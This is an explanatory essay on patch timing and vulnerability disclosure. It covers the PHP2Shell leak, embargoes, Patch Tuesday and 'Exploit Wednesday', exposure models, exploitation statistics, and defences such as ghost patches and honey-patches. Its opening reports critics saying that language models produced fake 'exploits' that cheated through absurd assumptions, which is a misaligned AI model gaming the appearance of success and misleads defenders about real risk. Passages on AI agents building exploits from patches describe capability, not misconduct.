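Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that public proofs of concept had appeared by the day of the patches. It was hard to tell which were any good. Daubois thought that one unverified collection, passed on by another security company, had merged the two flaws into one. Silcock mentions critics who complained that language models were producing "exploits" that cheated or made absurd assumptions, such as a server that would already run any PHP code the attacker uploaded, in which case the attacker wouldn't need the flaw. The number of exploits in circulation was therefore a poor guide to the danger, although the researchers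 who reported the main flaw had demonstrated a real attack on a common configuration with its default settings.

Decoy servers give a more useful record of what attackers tried. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports requests from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours. The earliest arrived at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the CVE numbers began to spread and 16 hours before the patches. It was one of a group of requests that tried to exhaust PHP's memory. Requests from five of the nine addresses targeted the upload-tracking feature instead, and the first of those came nearly two and a half hours after the patches were released. Those attackers could have learned about the feature from the patch or the advisory, or from the previous day's rumours. OffSeq's decoys only recorded requests and couldn't be broken into, so they can't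 show whether any of these attacks would have worked.

Amazon's record from 17 October is harder to explain because it predates the known leak by three days. The attacker may have found the flaw independently, or someone covered by the embargo may have leaked it or tested an exploit carelessly.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), published on 30 October, says a wave of mass hacks was "largely averted". Later coverage is more dramatic. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the exploit was ravaging servers by 4 November, and Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to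 Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) calls the flaws "widely exploited".

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Attacks may have increased in November, or the later writers may have been counting attempts, which were certainly widespread. The most specific reports point to many attempts but few confirmed break-ins. When thousands of operators patch within hours or take their sites offline, there should be few victims, so the low number doesn't show that people overreacted.

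### The case against embargoes

Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes no longer give maintainers extra time, and that conventional procedures for security fixes will have to change. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, agrees that this speed of discovery looks incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passed the warning on to a wider audience.

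But Madhavapeddy had already published the fix when the cohttp probes arrived, so the probes don't show an embargo failing. If watchers do react within ten minutes, developers have a reason to keep fixes private until the release is ready. The Firefox researchers recommended this in 2011, and Cornelißen reaches the same conclusion.

The agent's exploit is more of a problem for embargoes, because it suggests that maintainers may have to hide which part of the program they are worried about as well as the details of the flaw. Madhavapeddy thinks a question on a mailing list or an odd change in an abandoned branch of the code could be enough to set off somebody else's agent. One of Schneier's readers compared this to traffic analysis, in which an eavesdropper who can't read a group's messages learns something from changes in the group's behaviour.

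PHP's embargo gave its developers ten weeks between Calif's report and the leak, which they needed to write a very large repair. If they had reviewed the fix in public, as Madhavapeddy did, attackers could have been reading it for 26 days before the release. Instead, news of the flaws got out 23 hours before the patches. A leak is most likely close to the release, because more people usually have to know about the fix by then so that suppliers and hosting companies can prepare. But a leak at that stage also does less damage if the patch is almost finished.

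The ten-week embargo carried a different risk, that attackers would find the flaw themselves while users didn't know to take precautions. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same underlying problem within 13 days. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so those two reports may not be fully independent, but Silcock says that Wiz used a Google model. If defenders could find the flaw separately with available models, so could attackers. Such a long embargo is riskier now than it was when few people could have made the same discovery.

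Maintainers also have many more vulnerability reports to keep confidential. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Around three quarters of them contained something worth investigating. CVE numbers were taking three or four weeks to arrive instead of two or three days, so Craig-Wood was releasing fixes without them. PHP's security team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and mid-October, and that work delayed real fixes.

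### The cost of working in private

Developing a fix in private excludes most of the people who might notice a mistake in it. Madhavapeddy published the cohttp fix early for this reason. The loss is greater for a change like PHP's, which could affect add-ons whose developers don't know about it and can't test them in advance.

PHP's fix was incomplete. In November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches covered what the PHP2Shell fix had missed. The early release probably didn't cause the gap, since a developer had written the final version two days before the leak. More reviewers might have caught the problem, but public review would have shown attackers the whole flaw at the same time.

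AI models can replace some of the missing reviewers, but not every maintainer can use the best ones. PHP's team had a scan by Claude Mythos and tools from OpenAI, but Fable refused Madhavapeddy's request. Cornelißen points out that such restrictions affect maintainers first, because attackers can switch to models without them.

Developing a fix in private also requires people who can set aside their other work. From 11 August, the memory flaw was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The foundation says it couldn't have put several people on the problem full time without its funding. Most libraries have far less money, and their maintainers will often keep posting security fixes in public because they need the help.

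## Exploit Wednesday: the race between attack and installation

For Windows, the race between attackers building exploits and administrators installing patches has started on a fixed day of the month since 2003.

### Why Microsoft moved to monthly releases

Microsoft used to release each patch when it was ready. It later settled on Wednesdays, with urgent patches on other days, and administrators struggled to keep up. *Microsofts Patch-A-Month Club* (Livingston, 2003) counts 72 security updates in 2002, almost one every five days. When the Slammer worm struck in January 2003, about 200,000 database servers still lacked a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Livingston blamed burnout for the unpatched servers, which included some of Microsoft's own.

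On 9 October 2003, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that the company would release patches once a month. Microsoft (2003) said this would make updates more predictable and manageable for IT administrators. Customers' most common request had concerned patch timing, according to Microsoft's *10 Years of Update Tuesdays* (2013). Microsoft released the first batch on Wednesday 15 October and moved to the second Tuesday of each month from November. That day soon became known as Patch Tuesday.

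The monthly schedule let administrators book staff and maintenance time in advance. They also had longer to test each batch and could install several patches with one restart, a benefit Microsoft stressed in a paper quoted in Bekker's *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin* (2003). Microsoft also put its release notes in one place, so customers no longer had to search through separate support articles. Other companies later timed their own updates to match, according to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023).

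The disadvantage was that Microsoft held finished patches until the next scheduled release. It could release a patch completed on 10 November 2003 the next day, but would hold one completed on 12 November until 9 December. Livingston put the average delay at about two weeks. Microsoft promised exceptions when customers were at immediate risk, but it could make them only for attacks it knew about. One security company director complained that the schedule simplified patching "at the expense of network security".

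The delay does little harm if attackers learn of a flaw only from its patch, because they have to wait for the patch too. But it gives an extra two weeks to attackers who already know of the flaw and haven't been noticed. Livingston thought the schedule could still be worthwhile if companies set aside staff every month and so installed patches much sooner than before.

### What "Exploit Wednesday" meant

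A fixed date also helped attackers plan. Even in 2003, Bekker described a Microsoft bulletin as the starting line for a race between IT departments and hackers trying to reverse-engineer the flaw. With monthly releases, attackers knew when to have people ready and could choose from a whole month's flaws at once.

Some security professionals began calling the day after Patch Tuesday "Exploit Wednesday". It isn't clear who coined the phrase, but it was already in use when SC Media published *2 minutes on…Hackers hit Patch Tuesday*. That article is undated but probably comes from early 2007, since it mentions a series of Word exploits the previous December. In October 2007, *Are Patches Leading to Exploits?* (Leffall, 2007) applied the phrase to the second month in a row.

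People used the term "Exploit Wednesday" for two different tactics. Some attackers used patch diffing to attack anyone who hadn't updated. Others already had an exploit for an unpatched flaw and saved it until around Patch Tuesday, so that it would work for as long as possible before the next scheduled release. According to SC Media, some exploits appeared up to a week before Patch Tuesday. That presumably left Microsoft too little time to write and test a fix for that month's release, so the exploit could remain useful for five weeks or more.

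The 2007 examples don't clearly involve patch diffing. In October, the security company Symantec found a malicious Word file on the Wednesday after the patch release. Its researchers opened the file with various combinations of Word versions, patches and languages, and every version except Office 2007 crashed. An exploit built from a patch shouldn't work on a copy that has the patch, but it's unclear whether the researchers tested that month's patch. Symantec's Alfred Huger thought that patches gave hackers a list of weak spots, but he also believed that attackers held exploits back and released them alongside patches as a distraction.

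### Whether attacks cluster after a release

The best evidence comes from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. It studied 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. For 41 of them, the first known attack came after the patch. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 12% of these 41 (about 5) within a day, 29% (about 12) within a week and 56% (about 23) within a month. Only two took more than six months.

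The first attacks cluster soon after disclosure. If they had been spread evenly over six months, there would probably have been none on the first day. But seven in ten of these flaws had no known attack in the first week, so "Exploit Month" describes the pattern better than "Exploit Wednesday".

Exploits have since clustered closer to the release. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit, compared with 18 of 41 in 2023. Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited high- or critical-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation. The samples are small and the companies chose their flaws differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

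An AI research agent found a February 2026 flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

These figures all cover other companies' products as well as Microsoft's, and many of the flaws attackers now use have little to do with Patch Tuesday. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who puts 44% of the exploited flaws listed in 2026 in edge devices and in tools for IT management or remote access. (An *edge device*, such as a firewall, sits between an organisation's network and the internet.) About four in ten are in operating systems, browsers and similar software. Even if attacks on Windows did peak on the Wednesday, the peak would be hard to see in these figures.

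### A simple model of exposure

It's possible to calculate roughly how much an early exploit matters. Let U(t) be the fraction of machines still unpatched t days after a release, and suppose that a working exploit appears on day E. The average exposure per machine is

exposure = ∫ U(t) dt, from t = E onward

The integral adds up the unpatched share for every day after the exploit appears. If 40% of machines are unpatched on a given day, that day adds 0.4 days to the average. Machines patched before the exploit appeared add nothing.

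The simplest assumption is that the same proportion of the remaining machines install the patch each day. Then U(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the daily rate of installation, and

exposure = e^(−λE) / λ

Exponential installation is an assumption made to simplify the calculation. The table applies it to a prompt organisation that patches 90% of its machines within seven days (λ ≈ 0.33) and a slow one that patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 30 days (λ ≈ 0.023).

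| When the exploit appears | Prompt organisation | Slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch | 10 days | 50 days |
| 1 hour after the patch | 3 days | 43 days |
| 3 days after | 1.1 days | 40 days |
| 7 days after | 7 hours | 37 days |
| 30 days after | 14 seconds | 22 days |

The 14 seconds is an average across all machines. After 30 days, the prompt organisation would have about 5 unpatched machines out of every 100,000. Each would remain exposed for another three days on average, and spreading those days over all 100,000 gives 14 seconds per machine.

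When the exploit appears after an hour instead of 30 days, the prompt organisation's exposure increases by a factor of about 19,000, while the slow organisation's only doubles. With a 30-day delay, the prompt organisation patched almost all its machines before the exploit existed, and it loses nearly all of that protection when the delay shrinks to an hour. The slow organisation had much less protection to lose because half its machines were still unpatched on day 30.

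The result is reversed when measured in days. The prompt organisation gains three days of exposure per machine, while the slow one gains nearly 22. Prompt patching is still well worthwhile, since three days of exposure is much better than 43.

The 19,000-fold increase depends heavily on the assumption that almost no machine goes unpatched for long. Suppose 1% of the prompt organisation's machines are old or forgotten and get patched at the slow rate. The average exposure to an exploit that arrives 30 days after the patch is then about five hours instead of 14 seconds, nearly all of it on that 1%. Moving the exploit to the first hour raises this average only about 16-fold. Most real organisations have machines like these, so they probably had less protection from slow exploits than their usual patching speed would suggest.

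The first row of the table shows a zero-day. Every machine is exposed for the seven days before the patch, and administrators cannot shorten that period.

In the model, an exploit also becomes available to every attacker as soon as one person has it. The model measures exposure rather than break-ins, and an obscure machine may go unpatched for a month without anyone attacking it.

### How quickly people install patches

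The available measurements look more like the slow column. In July 2002, a serious flaw was announced in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, repeatedly checked vulnerable servers and found that more than two thirds still lacked a fix two weeks later. Under the exponential assumption, patching half of them would have taken at least 24 days.

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues studied desktop software on a much larger scale, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. They examined 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including browsers and document readers. By the time exploits appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines that had been patched was at most 14%. Programs that updated themselves automatically did considerably better.

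They also found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs typically came out 11 days apart, and in the worst case 118 days apart. Anyone who read the first patch could use it to attack the second program, whose users had nothing to install yet. A user could also patch one program and overlook the other copy of the flaw on the same computer.

Surveys of companies suggest that long delays are still common. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to patch critical systems. This is a share of companies, not machines, so it can't go straight into the model. But these companies often look after other organisations' systems, so their delays can affect many customers.

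Even the prompt column may be optimistic. It is based on 90% of devices having installed an update by day 7, but Windows Autopatch has typically only offered the update to 90% of devices by then.

The number of patches has also grown. Microsoft's November 2026 release fixed 1,093 flaws, and Krebs notes that a year earlier the company averaged around 100 a month. The increase matters less for an ordinary Windows computer, where one cumulative update installs all the Windows fixes together, than for products such as SharePoint and Exchange, which administrators patch separately. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) points out that someone has to decide which of these patches to install first, and reading the whole list is no longer practical.

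### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Google and Mandiant publish the best-known figures for time to exploit. They measure from the release of the patch, so the time is negative if attackers exploited the flaw before then. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It was 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that it fell to five days in 2023. It was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

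In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of its yearly report on break-ins, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. Exploits were also the most common way into a victim's network in 2025, accounting for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated.

Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about 67% higher. It attributed the increase to attackers quickly weaponizing dangerous flaws, and said there had been no flood of new zero-days. Time to exploit therefore matters more for N-days in 2026, but the well-known average is a poor measure of it.

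### Why the averages mislead

The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers usually strike after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after their patches and a tenth 115 days before its patch. The average is (9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days.

Counts show more clearly than the average time-to-exploit that zero-days are common among exploited flaws. They made up 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 study, or 70%. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025. If these belong to the same set as Google's 127 exploited flaws, the share was 71%, almost unchanged. The average time-to-exploit nevertheless fell by 12 days, but we can't tell from the average whether attackers were using zero-days for longer before anyone noticed or exploiting N-days sooner.

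The distinction is essential for patch diffing because an attacker who acts before the patch is released can't have learned from it. The combined average could rise in 2026 if N-days become a larger share of the total, even if attackers who use patches keep getting faster. A separate figure for N-days would be much more useful.

Even without negative values, a few slow cases can dominate the mean. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time until CISA adds a flaw to its list of those under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Half the flaws were added within five days, so an administrator who relied on the mean would overestimate the time available.

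The companies also measure between different events. Google measures from the patch, whereas Rapid7's figure of three days starts at public disclosure. CISA's listing date is when the agency had enough evidence to act, which may be well after the first attack. The difference between three days and −7 days is therefore almost no evidence of whether attackers sped up or slowed down between 2025 and 2026.

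Charrier and colleagues say their figures cover only zero-days that were detected and disclosed, and probably undercount attacks on edge devices, which usually can't run software that detects intrusions. If investigators later discover an earlier attack, the time to exploit becomes shorter or more negative, and a vulnerability classed as an N-day may turn out to have been a zero-day.

Recent figures are also biased toward fast exploits, because the slow ones have yet to appear. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 could have entered Google's count by the end of that month only if attackers had exploited it within a few weeks. The slow cases from 2018 have had years to come to light, so comparing recent figures with that year's makes the newest exploits look faster than they are.

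These figures all leave out the flaws that attackers never use. Vendors and researchers disclosed more than 10,000 flaws in each of July and August 2026. Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the whole quarter, so its 71% amounts to about 30 flaws. Even a public exploit doesn't make an attack likely. Help Net Security reports that in Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of the flaws with a public exploit or proof of concept had no known attacks.

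The figures for 2026 as a whole are just as lopsided. Around 95,000 flaws had received CVE numbers by early November, and CISA had added 217 to its list. CISA also adds old flaws when it sees new attacks on them, so the 217 are not a strict subset of the 95,000. The gap still explains why Goettl advises security teams to act first on flaws with confirmed exploitation and leave the rest to the normal schedule. The risk is that the first victims of an N-day are attacked before anyone has confirmed exploitation.

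### Whether a patch increases attacks

A patch may not have caused the attack that follows it. Attackers might have found the flaw without the patch, and vendors may hurry to patch flaws that attackers are already using.

Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tried to distinguish between these possibilities in 2006. Their study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used records from decoy computers to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks.

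The answer changed when they accounted for how long each flaw had been public. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced the number of attacks. If the patch was also the first public news of the flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined, as one would expect if attackers were learning from the release. When attackers already know about a flaw, a patch mostly reduces the number of vulnerable targets.

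The study's evidence is 20 years old, and it can't show whether attackers got their information from the changed code or from the advisory published with it. Decoy computers also mainly record attacks aimed at anyone online, and are much less likely to record an attacker interested in a single target, such as a government ministry.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found a far larger increase in attacks after disclosure. For *Before We Knew It*, they searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously known that 11 of them were zero-days. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before the flaws became public. Afterwards, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

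That figure is the extreme case, and it starts from a very low base. A group with a zero-day tends to use it sparingly, because each victim makes discovery more likely. Once the flaw is public, the group has less reason to be careful, and other criminals can use it too. Security companies also know what to look for by then, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

In the SharePoint attacks of 2025, at least two groups exploited the main flaw before Microsoft's late July patches, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security. The later groups could have learned from the patches or copied attacks already under way.

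KBY Technologies counted 5,552 flaws that Microsoft had published in 2026 by the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. The number marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21. It would have risen to about 108 if each flaw had carried the same chance of attack as in 2025. CISA's additions for Microsoft products rose from 38 to 41.

So publishing more patches doesn't automatically produce more attacks. This may be because attackers need only a few good ways into a network, and many of the newly found flaws may not be worth using. Attacks may also take time to come to light. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7, quoted by Pogorelec, says people often confuse the boom in AI-driven discovery with a boom in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized". But Google's count across all vendors rose substantially, so Microsoft's figures may not be typical.

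These totals also don't rule out the effect Arora and colleagues found, since a patch could attract attackers to a particular flaw and leave them less time for others.

### Rescorla's case against finding flaws

Rescorla took the argument further in a 2005 article, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* If disclosure leads to attacks on people who are slow to patch, a researcher who finds and reports a flaw may do more harm than good, depending on whether attackers would have found the flaw themselves.

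Let p be the probability that they would. Let C_priv be the harm they would do in secret, and C_pub the harm that follows once a flaw is public. If the researcher does nothing, the expected harm is p(C_priv + C_pub), because people would eventually notice the secret attacks and the flaw would become public anyway. If the researcher reports the flaw, the harm is C_pub. Reporting is therefore better only if

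p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub)

If the two kinds of harm are equal, attackers must have more than a 50% chance of finding the flaw, rising to more than 80% if the public harm is four times as large. Rescorla suspected that most software contained so many flaws that two people would rarely find the same one.

Reporting flaws could still be worthwhile if it gradually reduced the number left to find. Rescorla looked for signs of this in four operating systems and found no clear evidence that the rate of discovery was falling.

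Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered the second point in 2006 with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put a lot of effort into security. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start did become less frequent over seven and a half years, but slowly, and half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment had also pointed out that Microsoft's bulletins sometimes credited more than one independent finder, which suggested that rediscovery was more common than Rescorla thought.

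Bilge and Dumitraş's results support both sides. Attacks grew enormously after disclosure, which makes C_pub larger, as Rescorla expected. But attackers had been using the flaws for most of a year without being caught, so C_priv was larger than defenders could have known.

Language models also affect both sides of the inequality. By speeding up exploits, they increase the harm after disclosure. If the two harms were equal and C_pub doubles, the required probability rises from 50% to 67%. But models also make attackers more likely to find the same flaw. The three reports of the PHP2Shell flaw within 13 days would be very surprising if p were still close to zero. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger.

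Rescorla's argument is weakest when attackers already have the flaw, because p is then 1 and the inequality holds however many new attackers the patch attracts. Zero-days made up 70% of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 study, but vendors often can't tell in advance which flaws will be zero-days.

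## Ways to limit what a patch gives attackers

Vendors have to distribute a patch to fix their customers' software, but they can try to make it less useful to attackers. After showing that a solver could use a patch to find inputs that crash the unpatched program within minutes, Brumley and colleagues suggested that vendors disguise the change, encrypt the patch until everyone has a copy, or deliver it to everyone at once. Vendors have mostly tried to deliver patches faster instead, and the other ideas have serious drawbacks.

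### Hiding the change

*Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it does the same work with different instructions. If a vendor obfuscated a whole file with every patch, a comparison tool might report thousands of changed functions, only one of which contained the repair. Obfuscation software is widely available, but it is hard to know how much obfuscation is enough. Brumley and colleagues give the example of replacing a multiplication by two with an instruction that shifts every binary digit one place left, which has the same effect. That might fool the tool they used, which compares the text of instructions, but not one that compares what the instructions do. Heavy obfuscation can also slow the program down for every customer.

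Large updates already hide repairs to some extent. One defeated Dahan's system, although Microsoft wasn't trying to hide anything. But Windows updates are always cumulative, and Xiao and colleagues still got kernel crashes for most of the flaws they tried.

Another option is to add fake repairs. *Ghost Patches* (Avery and Spafford, 2017) uses the term "ghost patch" for a patch that fixes a real flaw and also appears to fix others that don't exist. In a short example from a poster by Avery and Spafford, the real repair adds two numbers and exits the function if the total is negative. The fake repair calculates another number and checks whether it is less than 473, which looks like a safety limit but protects nothing.

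An attacker can identify a fake check by running the unpatched program on an input that fails the check. The input does no harm, so Brumley's system would discard it, as would a language-model agent that runs its own proofs of concept. Suppose a patch contains nine fake checks and one real one, and each wasted attempt costs $100. An attacker who tries the checks in random order wastes $450 on average. An attacker in a hurry could try all ten at once, which wastes $900 but takes almost no extra time. These sums are probably too small to deter attackers now, though the wasted attempts might have mattered when each one took an expert several days.

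A *honey-patch* hides which servers have been patched. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a program that can read past the end of a list. An ordinary patch checks the requested position and stops if it is too large. A honey-patch makes the same check, but when the position is too large, it moves the attacker's connection to an isolated decoy where the attack seems to work. The defenders can then watch the attacker and supply false data.

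Anyone who obtains the honey-patch can still read the check and learn about the flaw. However, when an attack fails, the attacker can no longer tell, and so doesn't know to move on to another server. If enough organisations used honey-patches, attackers would find it harder to pick out those that hadn't patched yet. But each organisation would have to run a convincing decoy and make sure nobody could break out of it, which would be hard for one that is already slow to install patches.

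Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and two students at New York University went further and proposed filling programs with *chaff bugs*, flaws that look exploitable but aren't (Swinhoe (2018), in *What is a chaff bug?*). Dolan-Gavitt told CIO Dive that the bugs looked artificial, that "hackers would know better" and that nobody should try the method yet. The fakes would also waste honest researchers' time. No major vendor appears to use chaff bugs or ghost patches.

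Vague advisories are much more common because they take the vendor no extra effort. They cause attackers some trouble; Dahan's system, for example, mixed up several flaws with similar descriptions. But the Firefox agents in Xiao and colleagues' study had no advisory, and the best model still produced eight exploits. Administrators, however, may have only the advisory to help them decide which patches to install first.

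Google's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* recommends treating every update as equally important and warns against using the release notes to set priorities, even for flaws that attackers are known to be using. This advice is reasonable for a browser that updates itself, but much less practical for SharePoint administrators, who may have to take the server offline to install a patch and need to know how soon they must do it.

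### Encrypted patches

Brumley and colleagues proposed that a vendor send out an encrypted patch, unreadable without a key, over several days so that its servers could cope with the demand. The vendor would then broadcast the key, and every computer with the patch could unlock and install it immediately. A 128-bit key is 16 bytes, so sending it to a billion computers would take about 16 gigabytes, excluding message overhead.

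Encrypting the patch doesn't protect a laptop that is switched off when the key goes out. Delaying the key also does harm if somebody is already exploiting the flaw, because customers have a fix on their computers that they can't use yet. The researchers left open whether a vendor should encrypt a patch when a few attackers have an exploit and most don't. That situation isn't rare, since many exploited flaws start as zero-days.

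Encryption also solves a fairly small part of the problem today. It removes the head start attackers get by downloading a patch before other users, which in 2008 could be a day or so. Most of the delay in large organisations now comes from testing, staged installation and restarts. Administrators can't test an encrypted patch, so they would start testing when the key arrived, just as attackers started analysing it. Encryption doesn't help projects that develop their fixes in public, because attackers can read the fixes before the patch is released.

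The third suggestion was to have computers pass patches to one another instead of all downloading them from the vendor. This might get a patch to everyone sooner, but the researchers doubted it would be fast enough, and it doesn't help computers that are offline.

### Telling some defenders early

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives selected security companies details of flaws before Microsoft releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't updated. Partners normally get the information two weeks before Patch Tuesday and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

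After the SharePoint attacks of July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked the flaws. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that the company then limited access for partners in countries that require firms to report vulnerabilities to the government, which would include China. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. They used to receive proof-of-concept code and now get "a more general written description" when the patch comes out (Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*).

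A leak would help explain how attackers got past the first SharePoint patches so quickly. If they had the proof of concept two weeks early, they could have used that time to learn how the attack worked, and then needed only to find what the patches had missed. But public reports describe the leak only as a suspicion, and the attackers had time to find the bypass without one.

It was not the first such case, as FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) points out. Leaks are hard to avoid in any large programme. Suppose 100 partners each have a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a given month. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

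1 − 0.999^(100 × 12) ≈ 70%

Halving the number of partners reduces this to 45% but leaves the customers of the excluded companies without early protection. Under Microsoft's new rule, the affected partners lose their head start, because they can begin work on their protections only on the day that everyone else can start comparing files.

### Withholding details after the release

A researcher who reports a flaw can delay publishing the technical details until people have had time to patch. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so the details of a flaw fixed on day 85 would be published on day 115.

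The 30-day delay protected users better when attackers needed weeks to work out the details themselves. It still helps against people who can only copy published exploits. Someone who starts from the patch, as the agents in the Firefox and Windows tests did, may have an exploit on the first day. Defenders who want to detect attacks have to do the same analysis or wait for the details.

In July 2025, Project Zero began publicly naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, along with the date of the report and the 90-day deadline. Willis (2025) says the aim is to shorten what Project Zero calls the *upstream patch gap*. For example, a chip maker might fix a driver, but the phone makers that use it take months to include the fix in their own updates. With early notice, the phone makers know to start asking about the fix.

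Willis says this won't help attackers, because Project Zero withholds anything that would materially help them find the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers do learn from a notice that one product is worth searching, and Madhavapeddy has since argued that a mere rumour can be enough for an AI agent. How much a notice gives away probably depends on the size of the product. An entry from 30 October 2026 in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker names only Apple's "Image Frameworks", which leaves a great deal of code to search. The same notice about a small library could come close to identifying the flaw. Project Zero called the policy a trial, and it was still running in November 2026.

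### Releasing and installing patches faster

Vendors have changed their release schedules a good deal in 2026. Mozilla used to publish a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one planned smaller update in between. In May, it announced a planned opportunity for a smaller update in each of the three weeks between major versions, because finished fixes were sometimes waiting weeks to go out (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). From 1 September, it moved to a major version every two weeks.

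Google made the same change to Chrome a week later. Chrome's release cycle was six weeks in 2010 and four weeks from 2021 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google puts Chrome updates on the fast track with its newest release*). The shorter cycle probably matters less for security than it seems to, because Chrome already released finished security fixes every week. The pilot of two security updates a week, described in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), is a more important change.

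Microsoft has kept Patch Tuesday, although the October release contained a record 1,413 fixes (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Microsoft (2026) told customers to expect more urgent patches outside the schedule. Adobe now publishes on the second and fourth Tuesdays of the month, and Apple has said it is doing something similar (Zero Day Initiative, 2026, *The July 2026 Security Update Review*).

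If developers finish fixes at random times, the average fix waits half the interval between releases, or slightly longer if the intervals are uneven.

| Software | Schedule in late 2026 | Average wait for a finished fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | weekly security updates (pilot: two a week) | 3.5 days (pilot: 1.75 days) |
| Firefox | every two weeks, plus smaller updates when needed | up to 7 days |
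| Adobe products | two Tuesdays a month | about 8 days |
| Windows | one Tuesday a month | about 15 days |

The wait is riskier for Chrome and Firefox because attackers can read their fixes before release. Even 1.75 days is much longer than the 12 hours in which Mythos Preview produced its eight Firefox exploits. More frequent releases can't stop attackers from having an exploit before a fix ships, but they leave less time to use it, which makes writing one less worthwhile.

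Users must then install the update. Chrome downloads updates automatically but applies them only when it restarts, and people put off restarting. Google says it takes one to two days to assess a flaw and write, test and release a fix, so the delay before a restart can account for a large part of the risk. Google is developing a method that replaces Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. On Macs, Chrome already restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

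Microsoft's equivalent is the *hotpatch*, which repairs Windows while it is running. Windows Autopatch has used hotpatches by default since May 2026, and Microsoft estimates that they protect devices three to five days sooner on average (*Windows Autopatch is enabling hotpatch updates by default*). The January, April, July and October updates still require a restart. September's update also required one because it changed components that Microsoft can't replace while Windows is running (*September 2026 Windows security update requires a restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026)). So at most three of the first six monthly updates under the new default avoided a restart.

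Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) cites Microsoft as saying that fewer than half of a sample of company devices had an update two weeks after its release. Under the exponential model of the previous section, machines would be exposed for an average of at least 20 days if an exploit appeared immediately. Saving three to five days would be useful, but most of the exposure would remain.

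### When the update itself does harm

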